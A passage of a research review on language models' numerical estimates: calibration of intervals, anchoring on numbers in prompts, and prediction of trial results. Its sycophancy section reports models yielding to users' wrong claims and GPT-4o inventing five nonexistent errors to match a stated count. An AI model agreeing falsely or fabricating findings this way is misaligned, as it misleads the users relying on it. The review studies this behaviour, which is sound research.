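Here y is the true value and F(x) is the model's probability that the true value is x or less. The term 1[x ≥ y] is 0 below the true value and 1 at or above it, which is what F would be if the model put all its probability on the true value. The score adds up the squared gap between the two curves, so lower is better. Suppose a group's mean weight is 80 kg and the model gives a bell curve centred on 84 kg. With a standard deviation of 4 kg, the score is 2.4. It rises to 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1 kg, because the curve is too narrow for the error, and to 5.0 with 20 kg, because the curve is too wide. A single answer of 84 kg, with no spread, would score 4.

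Only one model beat the five-case baseline on this score in any domain, and by only 1%. The best model overall, o4-mini, scored 1.01 times the baseline on financing, 1.17 times on health and 2.42 times on job adverts, where higher is worse. Its stated uncertainty was a poor guide to its accuracy in some domains. On financing, even the best models needed three standard deviations either side of their central estimate to include 80% of the true values, compared with 1.3 for a well-calibrated normal distribution. But on job adverts, the distributions were if anything too wide.

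Changing the prompts or model settings made no real difference. Renda and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of o4-mini, the sampling randomness of GPT-4o, and the opening instructions. They also asked for percentiles, or for a mean and a standard deviation, instead of the parameters of the curve.

Hobor and colleagues put 400 questions of the same type to more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. This test produced the very low coverage they found before correcting the intervals. Bigger models did better within a family. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% intervals contained 43% of the true values, while those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 contained under 10%. More reasoning effort produced wider intervals on average but no reliable gain in coverage or accuracy.

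Part of the shortfall may come from the wording. In a sample question, the model has to estimate the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness and give "a 95% confidence interval". In survey reports, that phrase usually means the margin of error from sampling, which is only one or two percentage points with thousands of respondents. A model that used this margin would give a very narrow interval, even if it had little information about Germans.

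The errors in the two sets of results also go in opposite directions, so no single rule of thumb could correct both. In the tests by Renda and colleagues, the true value fell too often in the lowest quarter of the distribution the models gave, so the models were guessing too high. On the health survey percentages used by Hobor and colleagues, the models' median guess was 18%, while the median true value was 40%.

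### Values that did not exist yet

QuantSightBench, a benchmark that Qin and Andriushchenko released in April 2026, tests forecasts of quantities, whereas most forecasting tests cover whether an event will happen. A program generated its 1,000 questions from news articles. The answers were due between September 2025 and January 2026, and the benchmark includes only models with a documented training cutoff before September 2025. In the main version, a model can run unlimited searches of about 320,000 news articles before giving a median and the lower and upper bounds of a 90% interval.

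Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 came last of the eleven models at 61.5%. All of them were overconfident, though less so than on survey statistics.

Some of the questions were easier than the design intended. Of the three examples that Qin and Andriushchenko print, only the one about the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply required a real forecast. Another asks how much annual climate finance developed countries agreed to provide by 2035. A model could recall that figure, because they agreed on 300 billion dollars in November 2024. The third asks for the confirmed deaths in the Air India crash of June 2025. A model could find that number in the news archive, because the total of 260 was public by July. If a fifth of all the questions could be answered by recall or lookup, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of those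 right, its coverage on the rest would be 74%.

Coverage fell as the quantities grew. For true values between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained the answer more than 80% of the time. Above 100,000, coverage was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several. The models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested on Fermi questions underestimated large quantities, and the same bias may contribute to the low coverage here.

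The misses were much smaller than on Fermi questions. GPT-5.4's interval score, calculated on logarithms as in FermiEval, averaged 7.32. If the logarithms are natural, its misses were on average at most about a factor of 4 beyond the nearer end of the interval, compared with about a factor of 1,000 for GPT-4o-mini on FermiEval. A published series provides a starting point that a Fermi question doesn't, because next year's value is usually close to this year's.

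When the prompt didn't ask for a specific level of confidence, GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75% to 68% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 74% to 67%. People who ask a chatbot for "a range" also leave out the confidence level, so they have no stated percentage to check the range against.

More reasoning effort also helped some models. In a version of the test that supplied background text but no search, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained two or three points, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, though the margin could be chance. On the survey statistics, however, Opus 4.5's typical error was 23% or 24% at every level of effort. Unlike the news questions, the survey questions came with no text to reason about, so the model had to rely on its memory, and thinking for longer does not add to what it remembers.

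Web search had similarly mixed effects. It improved the news forecasts, especially for the weaker models, but in a preliminary trial by Hobor and colleagues it more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error on survey statistics and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. This is probably because the statistics were computed for the test and appear on no web page, so a search returns figures for something similar. GPT-5.2's error roughly halved, but on only 32 questions, which is too few to rule out chance.

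### A quantity with known odds

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated confidence with known probabilities, so it doesn't need individual outcomes. In its test, LifeEval, the model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It then estimates the person's age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the chance of dying at each age for people who reach it. Multiplying that chance by the chance of surviving to that age, then adding the results for every age within the margin, gives the confidence the model should have stated.

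When the guess had to be within one year, the eleven models' average estimate of their chance of success was 34%, but the actual chance was just under 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average estimate was 81% and the actual chance was 92%. Their confidence rose as the task became easier, but by less than their actual chance of success. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

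The models differed far more in confidence than in the quality of their guesses. The best possible guesses would have succeeded only 56.8% of the time on average.

| Type of model | Average stated confidence | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% |

Averaged over the whole test, the reasoning models of 2025 were almost perfectly calibrated. But LifeEval is a favourable case, because hardly any quantity is better documented than human lifespan and, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, the models may have seen the life tables in training. Nearly all the uncertainty is about when people happen to die, which the tables describe. When someone asks how many hours a new computer system will save, the uncertainty comes instead from how little the model knows about the system and the office. A good score on LifeEval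 is weak evidence that a model can judge this second kind of uncertainty.

### Checks that need no answer

Some errors can be detected without a reference value, because the model's own estimates contradict each other. For example, a genus can't contain more species than the family it belongs to, and a family can't contain more than its order. Anyone can ask a model for the number of species in each and compare the answers, using separate conversations so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

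Birds suit this check because the models ought to know something about them, while the exact counts keep changing as taxonomists split and merge species. In 2026, an independent tester asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models 54 such questions each. Some models gave inconsistent answers, but the test was too small to rank the larger models.

A contradiction means that at least one number is wrong, but it may be wrong by very little. The two living species of ostrich are the only living species in their genus, family and order, so the right answer is 2 at every level. A model that answers 2 for the genus, 3 for the family and 2 for the order contradicts itself, though it is wrong by only one species. The fault is more serious if the whole range for a genus lies above the whole range for its family, because the stated uncertainty cannot account for it.

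The same logic applies to estimates that no one can look up. The hours saved in one department can't exceed the hours saved across the government, and the chance of a recession by June can't exceed the chance of one by December. A model's 95% interval should be at least as wide as its 80% interval for the same quantity. Passing these checks is much less informative than failing them, since a model whose estimates were all double the true values would also pass.

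### Whether overconfidence is shrinking

Newer models are less overconfident than older ones on some tests, but nobody has published a rate of improvement that applies across different kinds of question. Comparing FermiEval's 65% with QuantSightBench's 79% does not give one, because the figures come from different confidence levels and from questions that have little in common. Results can vary widely between tests even for a single model. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% intervals contained 43% of the true values on survey statistics, while its 90% intervals contained 65% to 73% of them on news questions.

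Comparisons within a single test are safer. Qin and Andriushchenko report that newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models generally had better coverage than their predecessors, though the gain could be tiny. GPT-5.1 reached 74.6% and GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain, and GPT-5.1 had the better interval score because its ranges were tighter.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. Michael and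 colleagues suggest that people who rate answers during training may reward a confident tone.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests the most recent models on invented data, so they could not have memorised the answers. A program makes up systems of causes and effects, generates data from each and writes a story around it. The models, which can write and run code, then estimate quantities such as the average effect of an irrigation scheme on soil erosion, and for some of these they also give a 95% interval. The table shows an error score for the numerical answers that combines single estimates and intervals, with lower scores being better.

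| Older and newer model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | 1.31, 0.51 | 3.17, 1.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.75, 0.50 | 2.24, 1.22 |
| Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3 | 0.79, 0.46 | 1.89, 1.73 |

The OpenAI score fell by more than half in one generation on both exams. Kimi's small gain on the hard exam is within the variation between runs. The score depends on both the accuracy of the estimates and how well the intervals reflect their uncertainty, so it does not measure overconfidence alone. The task is also easier than estimating from memory in one respect, because the model is given the data.

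Even so, intervals were every model's weakest point, and coverage fell short of 95% on both exams. GPT-6 Astra led the realistic exam but came fourth on the hard one because of its intervals, which were poor when the data contained only noisy proxies for important quantities. Leban and colleagues found that, across all models, three quarters of the misses came from intervals that were centred in the right place but too narrow.

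## Experiments on anchoring

Most questions in the tests so far gave the model no figure to start from, but the questions people ask in practice often include one. An official may ask whether a new tool would save more than 5 million hours a year, or mention what another department saved. People's estimates tend to shift towards a number they have just seen, even when it has nothing to do with the question. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the number an anchor. Many language models show the same effect, but its strength varies greatly between models and depends on what the prompt says about where the number came from.

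### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune that landed on 10 for some participants and 65 for the others. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

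Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned this shift into a standard measure:

**anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)**

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36, so the estimates moved by a little over a third of the distance between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. To make anchors comparable across questions, Jacowitz and Kahneman collected estimates from a separate group who saw no anchor. They used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors. The index measures only the pull of the anchor, so a person who confidently gives the same wrong answer every time has an index of 0.

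The participants in these experiments had to compare the answer with the anchor before giving their estimates. There is less evidence that a number affects estimates just by being nearby. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* cites a 2008 paper that found such an effect. The contributor also cites a much larger replication of one of the paper's studies, and the replication found no effect.

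### A hundred questions for eleven models

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of anchor on language models. A model drafted the questions, and people filtered and checked them. Sixty questions copy the procedure of the wheel experiment. For example, the model being tested says whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimates the number. The other 40 each follow an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican in kilograms. Most of the models answered each question 100 times in each condition.

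The table shows the share of questions on which seven of the eleven models were anchored, by the researchers' definition.

| Model | Comparison with an anchor | Irrelevant number | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 68% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 35% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 32% | 15% | 25% |
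| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 33% | 5% | 22% |

These shares depend on the thresholds the researchers chose. A comparison question counted only if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4, the lower end of the usual human range of 0.4 to 0.6. The wheel of fortune result, at 0.36, would not have counted. An irrelevant number counted if it changed the answers significantly and by more than 20% on average, whether or not they moved towards the number. Some of the small models' high scores may therefore come from answers that changed without moving towards it. Qwen3's low score of 5% represents only two questions out of 40.

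The two reasoning models were anchored on the smallest shares of questions overall, but they were also very large, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reasoning. Even these models were anchored on about a third of the comparison questions.

### When it is rational to move

It may be reasonable for a model to move its estimate towards a number in the prompt. If a user asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, they may have picked 2,500 because it is about right, and a sensible estimator would take that into account.

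Statistics gives a rule for how far to move. Suppose that the model's own estimate and the supplied number are both unbiased, that their errors are independent, and that the errors have standard deviations σₘ for the model and σₛ for the source. The most accurate combination of the two gives the supplied number this weight:

**weight = σₘ² / (σₘ² + σₛ²)**

The weight is 0.5 if the user is as well informed as the model, and 0.2 if the user's errors are typically twice as large as the model's. A model that followed the rule would have an anchoring index equal to the weight, so an index in the human range could be right for a well-informed user. Comparison questions alone therefore can't show that a model is behaving irrationally.

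The same problem affects tests in which the number comes from someone with a stake in the outcome. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had models negotiate prices and found that anchoring influenced them much as it influences people. But a buyer can also infer something about what a seller will accept from the seller's opening price.

A number from a slot machine or a random number generator has no connection to pelicans, so it deserves no weight, and any consistent movement towards it is an error. A model might take the sentence as a hint, since people rarely mention a slot machine for no reason, but the prompt gives the number's source, and nothing about that source makes the number informative.

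*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) used this design with 100 factual questions. The model chose from nine possible answers, which included the truth and both anchors. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on one of the anchors. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. Both versions had the same nine answers, so the answer options could not explain any difference in results.

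All four models' answers moved towards the anchor. Owusu and colleagues measured the shifts as fractions of the range of possible answers, which ran from the low anchor to the high one. Adding the downward and upward shifts therefore gives a rough equivalent of the anchoring index, though based on averages instead of medians. For the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the sums are 0.34 and 0.09 respectively. The slot machine shifted the Qwen model's answers about as strongly as the wheel shifted those of Tversky and Kahneman's participants.

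Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested several more recent models with anchors of 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. One prompt attributed the anchor to an unrelated random number generator, and another attributed the same anchor to a reliable reference source. Jhang calculated the index from the logarithms of the estimates and anchors, so it compares their ratios. If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67, a ratio of 2.25. A model that estimates 110 after the high anchor and 90 after the low one has an index of ln(110/90) / ln(2.25), or about 0.25.

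When the anchor came from a random number generator and the model was asked for a single estimate, Qwen3-8B had an average index of 0.946. Its estimates after the high anchor were typically 2.15 times those after the low anchor, so it did little more than repeat the random number. The much larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.039, and its estimates after the two anchors differed by about 3%.

The average index was also small for two frontier models from 2026, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is encouraging, but Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for gpt-6.1-sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and reported their results only descriptively, because these models could recall so many of the answers in a preliminary trial. A random number in the prompt should not shift a model's estimate of the number of fjords if the model can recall the answer. The result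 for Sonnet 5.5 did not differ significantly from zero, which does not prove that the effect is absent. A stronger test would use quantities that the models can't recall, such as the survey averages that Renda and colleagues calculated.

### Probabilities, confidence and circuits

While the experiments above compare answers, *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) examined the probabilities from which a model draws its answers. For each prompt, the study calculated how likely the model was to continue with each whole percentage from "0%" to "100%", then averaged these 101 values, weighted by their probabilities. This can reveal a shift too small to change the most likely answer. The questions resembled the one about African countries, with the same anchors of 10 and 65 or other pairs 55 points apart. The study used the original question only as a check, because the experiment is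 famous and may have appeared in the models' training data.

In most cases, the high anchor raised the average answer. The size of the shift varied widely among the six models, which ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. To measure how much the anchor contributed, Valencia-Clavijo divided the prompt into four parts and scored the answers under all 16 combinations of parts present or missing. Models with larger shifts did not always show a larger contribution from the anchor. All six models are small and old by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a frontier model.

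A model's confidence in its answer helps explain why anchors affect some models more than others. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, and that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% and the anchor 35% ranks the right answer first, but a small shift in probability toward the anchor would reverse the order. The same shift would not change the answer of a model that gives a wrong answer a probability of 95%. Resistance to anchors is therefore not a sign of accuracy. A model has good reason to be unsure about a quantity that nobody has measured, so the wording of the question could matter most in those cases.

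Owusu and Feldman also found that susceptibility depends on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the slot machine experiment, my rough index above rises after instruction training in both model families, from 0.25 to 0.34 in Qwen but only from 0.08 to 0.09 in Llama.

In the same study, Owusu and colleagues traced the anchor's influence through these 7- and 8-billion-parameter models by looking for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. They measured how far the right answer's score exceeded the anchor's, with and without the anchor in the prompt. They then kept selected parts of the network as they were without the anchor and let the rest respond to it. Selecting connections between components restored the gap measured without the anchor much better than selecting whole components by the equivalent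 method. The scores were 0.92 to 0.97 out of 1 for connections and 0.60 to 0.71 for whole components.

Low and high anchors acted through largely the same connections within a model, but the location of those connections differed between model families. The most important ones began in the middle and later layers of Qwen and in the earlier layers of Llama. Huang and colleagues had also found the effect in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction training changed which individual connections mattered most but not their general location. A repair designed for one model might therefore fail on another, or on a later version of the same one. None of these studies traced the effect inside a frontier model.

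### Reasoning and repeated estimates

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of all questions on which each model was still anchored.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 40% |
| Tell the model to think carefully | 37% | 43% |
| Supply background knowledge | 51% | 40% |
| Give it a second turn to improve its answer | 38% | 48% |
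| Train it further on its unanchored answers | 33% | 37% |
| Have it set a standard, then rethink | 25% | 41% |

With about 100 questions, a change of two or three percentage points is only two or three questions. Only the last remedy, which makes the model reason in two stages, had a large benefit, and only for Llama. It reduced the share of comparison questions on which Llama was anchored from 38% to 19%, and Qwen's share from 43% to 35%. But with irrelevant numbers, the share rose from 29% to 33% in Llama and from 35% to 50% in Qwen.

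Evidence from other models is also mixed. Takenami and colleagues found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations. But *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) found that anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models of the time even when the prompt told them to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor. Models trained to reason at length seem to anchor less than older models that are only told to reason, though no experiment here separates the effect of that training from the effect of model size.

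Asking the same question repeatedly does not solve the problem of anchoring, because the anchor is in the prompt every time. Huang and colleagues found anchoring even though they calculated their index from the medians of up to 100 answers.

Jhang tested a different form of repetition, asking for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight, and taking their weighted average. In Qwen3-8B this cut the index for random numbers from 0.946 to 0.338. In gpt-oss-120b it raised the index from 0.039 to 0.197, so the typical gap between estimates after high and low anchors grew from about 3% to 17%. These are descriptive averages, not confirmed effects, but they don't support a general rule that more estimates mean less bias.

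Five estimates from one reply are not independent. In one example, gpt-6.1-sol gave a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, it gave figures from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

The format also had opposite effects in Jhang's other experiments. In one, Jhang told the models how a situation had turned out and then asked how likely that outcome was. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers 10.7 percentage points further from 100%, but moved Sonnet 5.5's 4.2 points closer. In a follow-up on probability problems, asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Averaging the same estimates with or without those weights changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came from asking for the weights rather than from using them.

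The order in which a model gives its estimates may also affect their accuracy. In a small pilot, GPT-4o mini's average error on probability problems was 10.9 percentage points with a single answer and 19.3 with five unordered estimates. It fell to 7.3 when the model first committed to one answer and then listed five in ascending order. The pilot had only four problems in each condition, so the method should be tested on a larger set before it is used.

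### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view even when that view is wrong. It overlaps with anchoring when the view is a number, as in "I think it's about 500". But an anchor can also be a number that nobody has offered as an opinion. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to keep the claim the same and change who makes it.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came from an apparently credible source, less often when the user endorsed it, and least often when a neutral third party did. They also followed a source more often when its stated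 record of accuracy was better. Telling a model that only an independent grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is largely a failure to weigh information properly, in which models give too much weight to the user's unsupported claims.

Earlier results fit that account less well. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner or as advanced changed the rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. A model that weighed opinions by their reliability should have responded more to that description. The newer models may be better at telling reliable opinions from unreliable ones, or a numerical record of accuracy may influence models more than a label does.

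A model that is less sycophantic can also be less willing to accept a correction from a good source. In a mix of cases where the suggested answer was right and cases where it was wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. *BASIL* (2025), which compares models' probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives, shows why judging a model by its final answer alone can mislead. A user's agreement with the conclusion increased the error when the model had already moved too far in response to evidence, but usually, by accident, brought the model closer to the correct probability when it had moved too little.

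These experiments used multiple-choice answers or probabilities of stated claims, but models also defer to users on numerical answers. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), every model tested lost accuracy on probability problems when the user suggested a wrong answer. Some otherwise strong models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable to the suggestion when the user gave a plausible justification for it.

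Challenging a model's answer can have a similar effect, even when the challenge adds no information. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports that when asked "Are you sure?", Claude often replaced its recommended price with a previously suggested one, even when that price was implausible. ChatGPT revised its prices more cautiously. A user may therefore get a different figure from a chatbot just by pressing for one.

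When a prompt presents a number as fact, it is harder to tell whether a model treats it as evidence or as an instruction. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages and told them how many language errors each contained. The stated number was two too high in one version of the prompt and two too low in another. The counts reported by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted by 82% to 94% of the difference between the two stated numbers. The counts from two Gemini models hardly changed, but those models found too few errors with every version of the prompt.

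The GPT and Claude models may have treated the number as correct or followed an instruction to find that many errors, and Yang's design can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, their agreement with the number was not evidence that they identified errors better. When GPT-4o was told that a passage with four errors had six, it reported one real error and invented five. Giving GPT-5.4 the true number raised its counting score from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the errors stayed at about 0.20.

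Reasoning can also lead a model towards the user's answer. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) uses "anchor" differently, to mean a sentence in the written reasoning that commits the model to agreeing with the user. In four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, agreement built up gradually as the model wrote. In the model Duszenko examined most closely, 41% of these sentences gave a plausible but false argument for the user's answer. A model's detailed justification for a number the user suggested may therefore result from the suggestion.

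## Predicting the results of randomised experiments

Most of the questions so far had answers that somebody could look up or calculate. People also ask models what difference something would make, such as how many more people would get vaccinated if the government paid them. Nobody can observe such an effect in a single person, but a randomised trial can measure the average effect. Predicting trial results is therefore the best available test of a model's counterfactual estimates.

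### Simulated survey respondents

The best-known test appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message, others don't, and everyone answers the same questions. All 70 experiments used nationally representative American samples, and the original researchers had preregistered each one, which means they filed a plan before seeing the results.

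Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary American, the material shown in one condition and the survey question, and asked how that person would respond. They did this for a representative range of people, then compared the average answers between conditions. If the average predicted support for a policy is 4.6 out of 7 with a persuasive message and 4.2 without it, the predicted effect is 0.4. The subtraction removes any error that the two conditions share, so a model that overstates support by one point in both can still predict the effect exactly.

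The predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones. The earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), found a correlation of 0.85 across a slightly different set of 476 effects, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. The Nature version also found high correlations for studies that were not public by the training cutoff, so memorised results can't explain the model's success.

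GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) had found the same on a single large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, those of 119 experts at 0.87, and GPT-3.5's at only 0.07. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that in the Nature study, combining model and human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. This implies that people and models make partly different errors.

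The sizes were much less accurate than the order. According to Bickley, GPT-4 typically predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the model on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy compares many interventions aimed at the same outcome in one large trial. The correlations were lower here but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters, so these effects seem to be hard for anyone to predict. Part of the drop may also come from a narrower range of effects, since interventions with the same aim may differ less than experiments on unrelated subjects.

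### Choosing an intervention and paying for it

Predictions that double the true size of every effect can still identify the best intervention. For example, a health authority could use them to choose between three letters that encourage vaccination, each costing £2 per person.

| Letter | Predicted effect | True effect | Predicted cost per extra vaccination | True cost per extra vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
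| A | 8 points | 4 points | £25 | £50 |
| B | 5 points | 2.5 points | £40 | £80 |
| C | 2 points | 1 point | £100 | £200 |

The model correctly ranks letter A first. But suppose the authority already runs evening clinics that produce an extra vaccination for every £35 spent. If it relied on the predicted figures, it would move money from the clinics to letter A, and each extra vaccination would then cost £50 instead of £35.

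The error also affects trial design. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who expects an effect of 8 points and gets 4 has recruited only about a quarter of the people needed.

Past trials can correct the scale. Suppose the model predicted effects of 10, 6, 4 and 2 points for four earlier letters, and the trials measured 5.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0.5. The best-fitting multiplier is:

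**scale factor = sum of (predicted × measured) / sum of (predicted²)**

This gives (55 + 15 + 10 + 1) / (100 + 36 + 16 + 4) = 81/156, or about 0.52. Letter A's predicted effect falls from 8 points to 4.2, and its cost per extra vaccination rises to about £48, so the authority keeps its clinics. Real use would require more than four trials, and they would have to resemble the new one.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) tests a more general form of this correction on simulated data. The effect estimated from the model's raw answers averaged about 0.75 when the true effect was 0.30, because the answers were on a different scale from people's. Calibrating them against human data recovered the true effect almost exactly. However, the simulation was designed to satisfy the method's assumptions, which may fail with a real model.

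### Field experiments in economics

A field experiment measures what people do in ordinary life, for example whether they take a job or give to charity. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested language models on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, the model read a description of the experiment and chose between the true finding, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when it reasoned step by step, compared with 33% for random guessing.

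This test measured only whether models could predict the direction of an effect. Chen and colleagues removed any numbers from the conclusions, so "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". A model could therefore score 100% without being able to estimate whether the training was worth its cost.

Chen and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. A consistent answer could therefore still be wrong, as with repeated Fermi estimates. Chen and colleagues suggest that complex social issues such as ethnicity and ethical dilemmas cause many of the failures, but topic and tone together explained less than 8% of the variation in accuracy.

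They also found that accuracy was highest for papers published in 2024, after GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023. This is some evidence against memorisation, but GPT-4o may have seen earlier drafts in training, because economists often circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) dealt with this problem by searching for the date when each result first became public. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026, after the cutoffs of the models tested on them. Vivalt gave each model the researchers' preregistered plans but no web access, and asked it to forecast the size of each effect directly instead of simulating participants.

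Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit that makes different outcomes comparable. On the 862 questions whose results appeared from May onwards, half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. For a yes-or-no outcome that half of people experience, such as having a job, that is about 2.7 percentage points. Small errors are easy when most effects are small, so the table compares the forecasts with two simple rules. The right-hand column shows the error after subtracting the part that comes from chance variation in the trials, which was possible for only 538 questions.

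| Forecast | Mean squared error | With the trials' sampling error removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect in any trial | 0.040 | 0.038 |

With sampling error removed, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was less than half that of either rule. The 80% intervals also contained roughly 80% of the results, whereas the intervals that models gave for survey statistics were very narrow. But the questions come from only 21 papers, and a few of those account for much of the error.

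The newest models had also largely stopped overestimating. Vivalt fitted a line predicting reported effects from forecasts, and its slope was 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. A slope of 0.86 means that when one forecast is 0.10 higher than another, the reported effect is on average 0.086 higher. Halving these forecasts, as GPT-4's simulated effects would have required, would make them much too small, so a scale factor has to be estimated from the same model, used in the same way.

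It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from newer models and how much from asking for the effect directly. The plans may also have helped. Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate when the plans were longer, and plans can include pilot results or the size of effect the researchers hope to detect. Someone with only an idea for a policy can't give the model that information.

### Vaccination in Sweden and Ghana

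A model's average performance over many trials is little help in deciding whether to trust its forecast for one particular trial. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) examined two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Official records showed who had been vaccinated. The study tested GPT-4o and four open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, all much weaker than the models in Vivalt's study.

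In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for testing. After training on related trials and surveys, the four open models estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o, with no extra training, estimated 4.2 points, which matches the figure in the published trial. That figure may have been in its training data.

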